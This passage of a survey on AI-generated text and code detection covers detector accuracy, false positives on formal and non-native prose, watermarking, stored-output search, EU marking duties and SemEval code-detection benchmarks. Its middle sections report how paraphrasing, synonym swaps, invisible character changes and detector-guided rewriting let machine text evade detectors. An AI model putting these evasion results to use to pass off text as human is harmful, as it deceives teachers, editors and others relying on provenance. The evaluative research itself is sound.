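Vendors also report nearly perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists the accuracy claimed by two of them: 99.98% on machine text for Pangram, and 99.76% with a false-positive rate of 0.08% for GPTZero. Independent tests come close to these figures, at least for ordinary text of reasonable length.

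In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source detector based on RoBERTa. The machine text included restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model of unpublished size released in early 2025. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Pangram almost never flagged human text or missed machine text on medium and long passages. Its highest reported miss rate was 2%, on short reviews by Gemini. According to Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot*, the other two commercial detectors kept false positives at or below 1% on longer texts, but all three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages of under 50 words. The open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's summary of the study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

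The research organisation Epoch AI tested the same three commercial detectors in 2026. It used 495 human passages by 99 authors, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing, all written before ChatGPT's release. When language models wrote from a simple prompt, no detector missed more than 0.7% of their passages, The Decoder reports. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. Even a detector that makes no errors on 495 human passages could have a true false-positive rate as high as about 0.6%.

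*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all models from late 2025 and early 2026. Both detectors identified all of them and flagged none of 200 human texts. But the human texts came from a benchmark published in 2024, and the companies may have trained on it. The companies also update their detectors, so the test doesn't establish whether the detectors had been trained on text from these language models. It measures how well the companies keep up with new models, which is what matters to a customer.

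*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a less favourable test, using scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, a false-positive rate of 0.02%. It was also tested on 400 abstracts rewritten by each of several language models, and labelled 6.5% of the versions by GPT-5 (2025) and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer as fully human. The share it missed also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

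Humans wrote these abstracts and a model revised them, so they contained human ideas and perhaps some human wording. That could explain why Pangram missed more of them than in the other tests, but not why its results differed between GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, which had the same kind of task. Even a leading commercial detector with very few false alarms can perform very differently from one model to another.

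General language models have recently become another option for detecting machine-generated text. Baidya and colleagues asked several to judge texts without special training. GPT-4o-mini (2024, size unpublished) did best among those given only instructions, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.91, while models with fewer than 2 billion parameters did little better than guessing. Newer models have since done better, and in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), the strongest current models match trained detectors and have false-positive rates near zero.

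The models in that study had to judge whether a person or a machine had produced a document's prose and, separately, its ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right for 27% of 860 documents, and GPT-5.2, from 2025, for 59%. Current leading models averaged 91%. One of these cost $27 for 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1, a specialised detector. Results were less favourable in another recent test, *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, where the newest generation of models missed 13.4% of the texts written by models of that generation.

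### Does recognising new models mean flagging polished prose?

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that a detector that can recognise text from new models will also tend to flag polished human prose. Before any fine-tuning, an encoder already orders texts by how typical their wording is, meaning how predictable it would be to a language model. Machine text is highly typical, so fine-tuning mostly amplifies this ordering. Whatever else the detector learns is specific to particular models and doesn't carry over to others. The detector therefore relies on typicality to recognise new models, and careful, formal human prose is also typical.

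Smirnov supports each step with experiments, mostly on encoders of about 110 million parameters. The texts from new models came from collections published in 2024 and 2025. On these texts, a simple classifier on top of an encoder that had not been fine-tuned had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.831 for the fully fine-tuned detector. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the simple classifier achieved 76% of the fine-tuned detector's improvement over chance.

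Smirnov then separated the fine-tuned detector's signal into the part that follows typicality and the rest. On new models, the first part had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86 and the second only 0.55 to 0.60. When Smirnov compared only human and machine texts that the network scored as equally typical, the detector's AUROC on new models fell from 0.85 to 0.58. It stayed at 0.99 on text from models the detector was trained on, so detectors do learn other clues, but these help little on new models.

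Making a text more or less typical also changes its score. A language model's temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely words, and raising it made 86 of 100 previously caught texts pass as human. Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native speakers, without changing their content, raised the detector's estimate that a machine had written them by 0.15 to 0.21. This was about three times the effect on essays that were already fluent.

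The false-alarm rates are very high, but they depend heavily on the threshold. These are the figures for one ELECTRA detector.

| Threshold | Human text | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Default | *New York Times* journalism | 33.5% |
| Default | Formal student essays | 70% |
| 1% false alarms on the reference human text | Formal student essays | 40% |
| Catches 90% of text from familiar models | Formal student essays | 5.5% |
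| Catches 90% of text from new models | Formal writing from other collections | 69% |

The last two rows matter most to the argument. New models' texts get lower scores, so catching them requires a lower threshold, and the detector then flags formal human writing as machine-generated. When the formal writing and the machine text came from the same subject area, the false-positive rate was 13% instead of 69%.

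Typicality seems to matter in its own right, though the training data suggests a simpler explanation. The reference human texts came from HC3, which is mostly Reddit answers, so a detector could learn to treat informal writing as human and everything else as suspect. Smirnov has some evidence against this explanation. The detector had *New York Times* articles in its training data and still flagged a third of them, and it flagged 72% of scripted dialogue, which is informal but predictable.

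Smirnov also makes the stronger claim that no method tested can remove the bias without losing the ability to recognise new models. Of the six types of correction tested, some preserved detection but moved the false alarms elsewhere, and others ruined detection of new models without making the detector fairer. Smirnov adds a proof that changing the threshold or rescaling the scores cannot equalise false-positive rates across groups of writers without changing detection. The proof assumes that the detector judges human text by typicality alone, so the conclusion doesn't follow for detectors that use other evidence.

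Several of Smirnov's results weaken the stronger claim. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which judge predictability relative to what a model would have written, were not biased against formal prose. Smirnov measured how often each method ranks a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one, so 0.5 means no preference. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.33 and Binoculars 0.45, while a method based on the plain ranking of words scored 0.91.

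Smirnov replies that Binoculars' fairness comes with weak detection. At the same false-positive rate, it caught 16% of new models' texts and a trained encoder caught 97%. That is a serious drawback, but elsewhere in the paper a classifier that measures typicality directly does only about as well as Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on new models. How much less a fairer method detects evidently depends on the test and the threshold.

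The trained detectors also varied widely in their bias against formal writing. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms on informal writing, four of eight flagged between 71% and 98% of formal essays, while the other four flagged between 2% and 12%. Smirnov reports a strong negative correlation between fairness and performance on new models across a larger group of 56 detectors. But the analysis leaves out 20 detectors that did badly on both, which makes the correlation more strongly negative.

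The evidence is weakest for recent models. On text from commercial models of 2025, the encoder's ordering before fine-tuning could not separate machine text from *New York Times* articles, with AUROCs of 0.5 or less. Fine-tuned detectors did better, so they must have used something besides that ordering. In Smirnov's tests on "unseen" models, about 25 labelled examples of each kind were enough to match a fully fine-tuned detector, but only when the machine examples came from the models being tested. Without those examples, the fine-tuned detector did better.

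The problem was easier to manage in a larger detector based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (2024). At its default threshold, it flagged 61% of *New York Times* articles. Resetting the threshold reduced this to 16%, and the detector still caught 90% of machine text. The detector's final decision depended much less on typicality, so the assumption behind the proof doesn't hold for it.

The commercial results fit a general law even less well. Scientific abstracts are formal and conventional, yet Pangram flagged only one in 5,000. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false-positive rates for both Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays, which applicants presumably polish. Also counting verdicts of "mixed" authorship as positives raised both rates, Pangram's by a great deal. An institution that accuses applicants over a "mixed" verdict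 would therefore have much less protection against false accusations than the headline figures suggest.

More varied human training data may explain the difference. Smirnov found that adding a few dozen formal human texts as labelled examples removed the simple classifier's bias without reducing its ability to recognise new models. But correcting for one group can harm another. In a related experiment, adding only essays by non-native speakers raised the false-positive rate on formal native essays from 68% to 72%. A developer would therefore need examples from every group of writers whose text the detector might check.

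## Text altered to escape detection, and detection without a classifier

Most of the machine-written text in those tests was unaltered model output. Someone who wants to pass off such text as human work can edit it, have another program rewrite it, or generate it with a model trained to avoid detection. CharBot got past domain-name classifiers by changing a few letters, but anyone altering an essay has to make sure it still makes sense.

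### Paraphrased text in 2023 and 2024

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter language model to rephrase whole paragraphs. They ran it once on 300-token continuations of Wikipedia passages and compared the detectors' recall before and after, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows the results for their heaviest rewriting.

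| Detector | GPT-2 text, before | GPT-2 text, after | GPT-3.5 text, before | GPT-3.5 text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 57.2% | not tested | not tested |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% | 0% | not reported |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% | 30.0% | 15.6% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 1.2% | 7.1% | 1.8% |

The rewriting changed the meaning little. On an automatic measure of similarity, 94% of the rewritten GPT-2 passages and 88% of the GPT-3.5 passages were closer to the original than a typical pair of human paraphrases are to each other.

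The study's best-known result is the fall from 70.3% to 4.6%, but that was for DetectGPT, the forerunner of Fast-DetectGPT, on text from a 2019 model. On GPT-3.5's text, DetectGPT detected little or nothing even before paraphrasing, and the two trained detectors already missed at least 70%. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 for low accuracy. The study is therefore better evidence that the detectors of 2023 were weak than that paraphrasing defeats good detectors.

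Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) published *RAID*, a shared benchmark of more than 6 million texts from 11 models, with 11 kinds of alteration. They tested 12 detectors, four of them closed-source, and found them "easily fooled" by the alterations, by unseen models, and by changes in how a model picks its words.

### Newer detectors and the same paraphraser

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors on a sample of the RAID texts, including texts rewritten by the 2023 paraphraser. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human text. Unusually, they altered the human texts too. The results for six of the detectors follow.

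| Detector | Recall, unaltered | Recall, paraphrased | Recall, some words replaced by synonyms | Paraphrased human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 59% | 22% | 20% |
| Lastde | 41% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Average word probability | 21% | 6% | 9% | 0% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 16% | 3% |
| RoBERTa trained on HC3 | 23% | 19% | 17% | 7% |

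The first four detectors measure how predictable a text is, and the last two are trained classifiers. Binoculars lost only six percentage points on paraphrased text. Shill and Nandi think this is because the paraphraser is also a language model and leaves its own signature on whatever it rewrites.

Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94 even as its recall fell. Paraphrasing raised many low scores but lowered some of the highest, and only the highest scores count towards recall at a 1% false-positive rate. A reader who saw only the AUROC would conclude that paraphrasing helps the detector.

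Replacing words with synonyms did far more damage to the detectors that measure predictability, because a synonym is usually less likely than the word the model chose. The trained classifiers were less affected, but they had caught fewer than a quarter of the unaltered texts. By an automatic measure, synonym replacement preserved meaning slightly better than paraphrasing, scoring 0.92 for similarity to the original compared with 0.87. Such a measure can miss awkward wording that a teacher or editor would notice.

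Which language model wrote the text affected eight of the nine detectors more than any alteration did. Binoculars had a perfect AUROC on ChatGPT's text but only 0.43, worse than guessing, on some text from MPT, an open model from 2023. All the texts in these tests come from collections made by 2024, so the recall figures may not hold for current models.

Light rewriting also did little harm to detection in other studies. When Baidya and colleagues had a small language model lightly rephrase ChatGPT's answers, no detector's AUROC fell. Heavier rewriting reduced the share that one small encoder caught from 99.5% to 67.5%, measured at its default threshold rather than at a fixed false-positive rate. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which trained encoders were nearly perfect on ChatGPT's answers but lost 12 to 13 points of accuracy once the answers had been translated, summarised or paraphrased.

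There is less evidence about commercial detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* describes a political science paper that Pangram and GPTZero both scored 1.000, meaning certainly machine-written. After the paper was rewritten to sound human, both scored it 0.000. A program had picked this paper because its scores fell the most, so the example shows that both detectors can fail completely on the same text, but not that they often do.

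### When a model rewrites a person's text

*ARB* is a benchmark that compares different versions of the same texts. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) reports that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 91% to 94% of the versions a model had written directly, but only 15% to 31% of human texts a model had rewritten.

Those figures are close to the last column of the table above, where Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 14% and 20% of paraphrased human texts. Shill and Nandi count such flags as false alarms, while the other benchmark counts them as correct detections. The detectors behaved similarly in both tests, but the researchers disagree about who counts as the author of a paraphrased text. A university that forbids any machine rewriting would find a recall of 15% to 31% far too low, but one that lets students have a machine polish their drafts would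 be wrongly accusing the students it flagged.

### Models trained against a detector

A model can be trained to evade a detector, whereas ordinary paraphrasing isn't aimed at any detector. In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026), this training raised a model's evasion rate from 1.5% to 98.5%, and the model evaded the detector mainly by simplifying its language. Shill and Nandi cite another 2026 study in which a paraphrasing model trained in a similar way reduced average recall to 0.1% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

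Tuning changes to evade detection therefore makes an even larger difference for text than it did for domain names, where random changes did about half as much damage as those selected by MaskDGA. Plain paraphrasing lowered Binoculars' recall by only six percentage points, while tuned paraphrasing reduced other detectors' recall to almost zero. The text figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but *Humanized but Still True?* also reports that rewriting guided by a detector evades even robust detectors, whereas plain rewriting can make a text easier to flag.

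The 98.5% applies only to the detector used in training. A student or spammer facing a different detector might do worse, though domain names tuned to evade one classifier often evaded others. Simpler language also hurts a graded essay, but perhaps not a product review.

Loss of quality can distort the measurements too. A detector may learn to recognise false statements introduced by rewriting, and a text that loses most of its content may pass only because little of it is left. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) checks for these problems by using GPT-5.5 to score each rewritten abstract for added and missing information. Many of the other results lack such a check.

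### Detectors trained on altered text

Adversarial training helped domain-name classifiers catch the tuned generators they had trained on, but it often helped much less with generators they had not seen. Does training a detector on altered text have the same limit?

In the most direct test, from *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026), known alterations fooled a retrained detector at most 2.5% of the time, but new kinds still got through.

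RADAR provides a second test, because its developers trained it against a paraphraser. It kept about seven-eighths of its recall on paraphrased text and two-thirds on text with synonyms. The RoBERTa classifier, which had no such training, kept about five-sixths and three-quarters, respectively. Both detectors' recall fell to zero on two kinds of character changes that a reader can't see. The classifiers differ in size and training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows no sign that RADAR's training helped, even with paraphrases.

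RADAR also did badly on human text that a program had translated into another language and back. It detected that a program had processed the text but could barely distinguish human originals from machine ones. Translating only the machine texts raised its AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96. When the human texts were translated too, RADAR flagged 37% of them, and its AUROC between the two translated sets was only 0.55.

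These results don't rule out useful transfer, because training on CharBot's names made an LSTM much better at catching DeepDGA's. None of these studies includes the equivalent experiment on text, which would involve training a separate detector on each of several kinds of alteration and testing every detector on all of them at a fixed false-positive rate.

Detectors can handle some alterations without retraining. Changes to individual characters are easy to reverse before detection, and Shill and Nandi found that this cleaning restored recall to between 86% and 104% of its original level. Cleaning also protects honest writers, since ordinary formatting can introduce odd characters. Before cleaning, one kind of character change made the detector based on average word probability flag 98% of human documents, compared with 1% after cleaning. A stronger version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 99.9%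 of the altered human documents, while a weaker version flagged 2%. Cleaning cannot undo a synonym or a paraphrase, because the altered text doesn't show the original wording.

They also tried paraphrasing every text before scoring it, reasoning that nobody can control what the defender's paraphraser will write. But this lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered texts, because the paraphraser overwrote much of the evidence. *Hitting a Moving Target* proposes a detector that keeps adapting to the text it processes in use, much like the domain-name detectors that learn continually.

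### Watermarks

A company that runs a language model can mark the text as the model generates it, instead of inferring authorship from style. Krishna's team tested one such watermark, designed by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, which biases the model's choice of tokens.

Before each new token, the system uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share γ of all tokens. The system then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often. The model can still pick a red token when no green one fits, and readers don't notice the change.

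Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in a text. In a text of T tokens without the watermark, about γT should be green by chance. If the actual count is G, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the count expected by chance. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text has 200 tokens. About 100 should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.1. If 130 are green, z is 30/7.1, or 4.2. Chance alone would produce a count this high in fewer than one text in 50,000.

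Editing weakens this signal. If rewriting destroys the watermark at half the positions, the 100 unchanged tokens still include about 65 green ones, but the other 100 include only about 50. The total falls to 115 and z to 2.1, just below the 2.3 needed for a false-positive rate of 1%. The watermark would still be detectable in a longer text edited the same way. With 800 tokens, about 460 would be green instead of the 400 expected by chance, and z would be 4.2 again.

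Krishna and colleagues found that the watermark withstood paraphrasing better than any other detector they tested. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its recall on GPT-2's text fell from 100% to 97.1% after the lightest paraphrasing and to 57.2% after the heaviest.

A watermark's great advantage is that its false-positive rate barely depends on the writer. A formal essay by a non-native speaker should contain about the same proportion of green tokens as a Reddit comment, because the lists don't depend on style. Very repetitive text is an exception, since the same pair of tokens gets the same colour every time.

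The method requires the provider's cooperation and a way for others to run the test without learning the key. It also needs text with enough real choices between words, because biasing the scores changes nothing when only one continuation makes sense, as in a quotation or a postal address. One provider's key cannot be used to test text from another. People who run a model on their own computers control the code that picks the tokens, so they can leave the watermark out.

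### Searching a provider's stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a different defence, in which the provider stores everything its model writes. To check a text, the provider searches the store for the most similar passage and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Paraphrasing changes many of the words but leaves the content much the same, so the search can still find the original.

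Comparing answers by meaning, using a neural network, found 87.7% of GPT-2's most heavily paraphrased answers among 3,000 stored ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Comparing them with BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method from search engines, found 97.8%. The watermark detected 55.8% of the same answers and DetectGPT 7.6%. On GPT-3.5's paraphrased answers, BM25 found 96.2%, while DetectGPT detected none.

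A real provider's store would be far larger than 3,000 answers. As it grows, more human texts will happen to resemble something in it, so the threshold has to rise. The researchers therefore repeated the test with up to 15 million stored passages.

| Type of passage | Recall on paraphrases, 1 million stored | Recall on paraphrases, 15 million stored |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Wikipedia articles | 90.0% | 80.4% |

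According to the paper, a popular service may answer millions of requests a day, so 15 million passages might be only a few days' output. If recall on the Wikipedia passages kept falling by about eight points for every tenfold increase in stored passages, it would be around 64% with 1.5 billion stored. This is a crude extrapolation from two figures, and a better search method could change it. The search also did poorly on short texts, catching fewer than a quarter of 20-token paraphrases and needing about 50 tokens to work well.

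Storing and searching the output looked feasible in 2023, when one estimate was that ChatGPT's output would take up 5 terabytes a month and that a search at that scale would take 130 seconds on a laptop. Privacy may be the harder problem, because the provider has to keep every user's output and let outsiders query it indirectly. Repeated rewriting also weakens the search. It reduced accuracy by 75% in an experiment cited by the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), though it's unclear whether the texts still had their original meaning by then.

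Krishna's team argue that their method contradicts the pessimistic conclusion of Sadasivan and colleagues, whose theorem limits detection when human and machine text are nearly identical. The theorem still holds for a detector that uses only the text. Searching the store provides additional information, just as a context-aware detector uses more information about a domain than its name.

The search resembles enumerating a DGA's domain names, since both compare an item with a list instead of judging its style. The domain-name list is much more powerful because analysts can compute it in advance and the operator can't alter the names on it. The provider can list a model's output only after the model has written it. No one else has that list, and users can edit the text afterwards.

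Because of this freedom, the search needs approximate matching, which requires a threshold and has a false-positive rate. A long random name in DGArchive, by contrast, almost never belongs to anyone else. Even a perfect match can mislead in both cases. A generated domain may already have a legitimate owner, and a student who asks a chatbot to correct an essay's grammar leaves a nearly identical copy in the provider's store.

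Both methods also miss output from generators they don't cover. A list of domain names is useless against new code or an unknown seed, and one company's store contains nothing from another company's model. If people run a model themselves, nobody else keeps a record of what it writes.

### Signed records of origin

A provider can also attach to a file a cryptographically signed record of which system made it and when. Anyone can check the signature with the provider's public key, and the check fails if somebody has changed the signed information. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, expects European providers to use C2PA, an existing standard for such records.

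A signed record of a file's origin gives a much firmer answer than a classifier, with practically no false alarms as long as the provider keeps its signing key safe and signs accurately. But it works poorly for prose, because the record is attached to the file and is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email. Someone who runs a model privately also has no reason to create a record, so the absence of one proves nothing.

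### The duty to mark text in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read and to make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

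The non-binding guidelines let providers choose their technique, such as watermarks, signed metadata or stored logs. The technique must withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks as far as is technically feasible. It is unclear whether a watermark that misses over 40% of heavily paraphrased text would meet this requirement.

The guidelines also distinguish between editing and writing, a line on which researchers disagree. They don't require a mark for grammar correction, minor polishing or translation, but they do for summaries and for paraphrasing that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. Source code and very short outputs, such as single words and captions, are exempt.

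A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives more detail. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that free-form text of more than 200 tokens must carry a watermark. A watermark is harder to detect in shorter text. In the earlier example, 130 green tokens out of 200 gave a z of 4.2, but the same proportion in a 50-token passage would give only 2.1. Images and other files usually need two kinds of mark, but one is enough for free-form text because it cannot carry metadata. Stored logs are optional, and PLMJ, another law firm, notes that they do not meet the legal requirements on their own.

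Providers that sign the code must also offer a way to check for their marks, in principle free of charge. By 2 February 2027, their watermark detectors must work together, so that someone with a suspicious text doesn't need to try each company's detector.

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to comply. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are good enough. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that accepted the section for providers. Signing commits them to mark text, but doesn't show how well the marks survive editing.

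People who use these systems have lighter duties under the Act. Anyone who publishes machine-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A student who uses a chatbot for homework does not have to disclose it under the Act, but the chatbot's provider still has to mark the text.

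The marking obligation covers open-source systems, but not a model released on its own, without an application around it. The Commission only encourages developers of such models to build in marking. Someone who downloads one and writes with it at home can therefore produce text that no company was obliged to mark.

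## Detecting machine-written source code

The EU's marking duty exempts source code, so a detector usually has nothing to go on but the code itself.

### What code reveals about its author

Language models show patterns in how they name variables and functions, what they explain in comments, and how they lay out lines. Like text detectors, code detectors look for these patterns using hand-made features, fine-tuned encoders, and measures of how predictable each token is. Some also parse a program into its abstract syntax tree, which records how the statements nest but not how the code is spaced.

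Code offers less evidence per token than prose because its grammar is strict. After `for i in range` in Python, a person or a model will almost certainly write an opening bracket. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) notes that measures of predictability, mostly designed for prose, do worse on code for this reason. Many teams also run a formatter, which rewrites spacing and line breaks to one standard and so erases most of the evidence in the layout. A small, well-defined problem may also have only a few sensible solutions.

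Short snippets are even harder to classify. When Chauhan and Nur cut the input from 512 tokens to 64, their detector's F1 score on familiar kinds of code fell from 0.993 to 0.946. Style can also be misleading. The detector flagged a person's very short, uncommented solution as machine-written and passed a GPT-4 function whose comments read like a tutorial.

### SemEval-2026 Task 13

SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, included a task on machine-written code in 2026. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), the training data for the main part of the task were 500,000 solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, C++ and Java, about 91% of them in Python. The test added five languages (Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript) and two kinds of program, research code and production software.

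*Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) gives the clearest comparison of familiar and unfamiliar code. The team tested three open language models as code classifiers, before and after fine-tuning. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and machine code.

| Model | Familiar code, untrained | Familiar code, fine-tuned | Competition test, untrained | Competition test, fine-tuned |
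|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.523 | 0.991 | 0.436 | 0.450 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.530 | 0.994 | 0.508 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.359 | 0.996 | 0.449 | 0.789 |

On familiar code, the three fine-tuned models look equally good. On the competition test, fine-tuning helped the two larger models a lot and the smallest hardly at all. The team's official entry, another version of the 32-billion-parameter model, scored 0.730, compared with 0.305 for the organisers' baseline, an encoder called CodeBERT.

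Much of the loss came from false alarms. In *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model that scored 0.480 at its default threshold. Flagging only the files that the model rated as certain to be machine-written raised the score to 0.698, placing them tenth of 81. D., S and colleagues (2026) raised their score from 0.47 to 0.56 by recalibrating their detectors without further training. In *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (G, M and colleagues, 2026), a detector caught 88% of machine-written code in unseen languages and kinds of program, but only 22% of the code it flagged was machine-written.

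Chauhan and Nur report a higher test score, 0.845. But they also report precision and recall, which require labels, and Skurla and colleagues say the organisers had not released the labels for the official test. The score therefore probably comes from a different, labelled sample and isn't comparable with the others.

The competition test introduced new languages and new kinds of program together, so it cannot show which lowered performance. About a third of its samples were also mixtures of code and text, which the training data lacked.

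### A new language or a new kind of program

Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Droid*. Their dataset, DroidCollection, has over a million samples in seven languages, with machine-written code from 43 models. It covers general software (mostly from GitHub), solutions to algorithmic problems, and research code. They trained an encoder with 149 million parameters on one kind of program at a time and tested it on all three. The table gives F1 scores in percent, weighted by the size of each class.

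| Training data | General software | Algorithmic problems | Research code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General software | 99.3 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
| Algorithmic problems | 49.6 | 98.3 | 60.8 |
| Research code | 47.0 | 48.0 | 72.6 |
| All three | 99.2 | 98.2 | 87.6 |

They also trained the encoder on one language at a time, counting C and C++ as one, and tested it on the other five. The median score was 89%, compared with 52% when it was tested on an unfamiliar kind of program. Related languages gave the best results. For example, the encoder trained on C and C++ scored 97% on Java but 74% on Python.

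A new programming language is therefore usually a smaller problem than a new kind of program. It is also easier to solve, since a file's language is easy to identify and a detector trained for that language can be used. Training on all three kinds of program removed nearly all the loss on general software and algorithmic problems. But these experiments did not hold out any language model, so they don't show how the detector would handle code from a new one.

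### A new model

*CodeMirage*, a benchmark by Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), isolates the effect of testing a detector on code from a model it wasn't trained on. It pairs 10,000 human-written files in ten languages with about 200,000 machine-written ones from ten models released in 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1. The human-written files date from May 2022 or earlier, before coding assistants were widespread. For each language, Guo and colleagues trained detectors on one model's code and tested them on code from the other nine.

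In *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), all ten detectors did worse on code from models not seen in training. Fine-tuned encoders were the most accurate overall, but their performance fell more than that of most other detectors. The best of them still had F1 scores above 0.80 on code from unseen models. The test had equal numbers of human-written and machine-written files, so flagging every file as machine-written would have given an F1 score of 0.67.

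At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was generally below 30%, and Guo and colleagues call the detectors impractical. But their test is severe, because each detector trained on only 700 human files and 700 files from a single model. A detector's developer would normally train it on output from many models, just as the domain-name classifiers trained on dozens of malware families before they were tested on a new one.

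Average results in CodeMirage were similar for all ten models, so no model stood out as Beebone did among malware families. Results were less even in AICD Bench, which has about 2 million samples in nine languages from 77 models in 11 families, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemini. In one task, the detector has to decide whether a person wrote a file and, if not, name the model family that produced it.

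The best detector, the encoder ModernBERT, wrongly flagged 0.4% of human-written files. It mistook 0.6% of the code from OpenAI's models for human work, between 7% and 20% of the code from most other families, and 47.6% of the code from the StarCoder family. The detector's training data included StarCoder code, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the misses. Orel and colleagues point out that the StarCoder models were trained mainly on human-written open-source code and may reproduce its style closely. The LSTM had the same trouble detecting Matsnu's domain names.

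ModernBERT was much worse at naming the right model family than at telling that code was machine-written. It recognised 85.5% of DeepSeek's code as machine-written but attributed only 7% of it to DeepSeek. Across all the detectors, the average macro-F1 for naming families fell from 0.149 on models in the training data to 0.046 on new models from the same families. Similarly, domain-name classifiers could block Emotet's domain names while attributing them to Ramnit.

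### False alarms on unfamiliar human code

Another task in AICD Bench resembles the SemEval competition. The detectors train on algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++, and the test varies the language and the kind of program separately. These are the macro-F1 scores averaged over all the detectors.

| Kind of program | Familiar language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.63 | 0.42 |
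| New | 0.20 | 0.21 |

A new programming language hurt detection more here than in DroidCollection, but a new kind of program again hurt it more than a new language did. Changing both was no worse than changing the kind of program alone. Over the whole test, every trained detector scored below 0.46, the score for random guessing.

Scores this low mean the detectors flagged nearly every file. The published baselines imply that about 22% of the test files were machine-written. A detector that flagged every file would then have a macro-F1 of 0.18, and several classifiers that used syntax trees scored exactly that. Team Duo's result at SemEval looks similar. If 22% of the files in that test were also machine-written, its detector flagged about 87% of the human-written files and almost the same share of the machine-written ones.

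Orel and colleagues found some human files that all the detectors flagged, but no machine-written file that all of them missed. The flagged human files differed from the human code in the training data, but they had no consistent signs of machine authorship, such as wordy comments or odd names.

The detectors also learned shortcuts from their training data. They gave too much weight to the standard opening lines of solutions to programming puzzles, and they often labeled human-written code as machine-written because it contained explanatory comments. People write few comments when solving such puzzles but many in research code, so a detector that has learned to associate comments with machines will misclassify scientists' carefully commented code.

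How well syntax trees work for detection depends on the test. In CodeMirage, where the language and the source of the human code stayed the same, a detector based on syntax trees slightly outperformed one based on the raw code. In AICD Bench, syntax-tree features were among the worst, because new kinds of program have different structures whether a person or a machine writes them.

These results differ from most of those on withheld malware families, where classifiers usually failed by missing the new names. They are closer to those of Sivaguru's LSTM, which raised many false alarms when it moved from popular websites to real traffic. In both cases, legitimate items caused more trouble than generated ones, and the remedy was a more representative sample of legitimate items.

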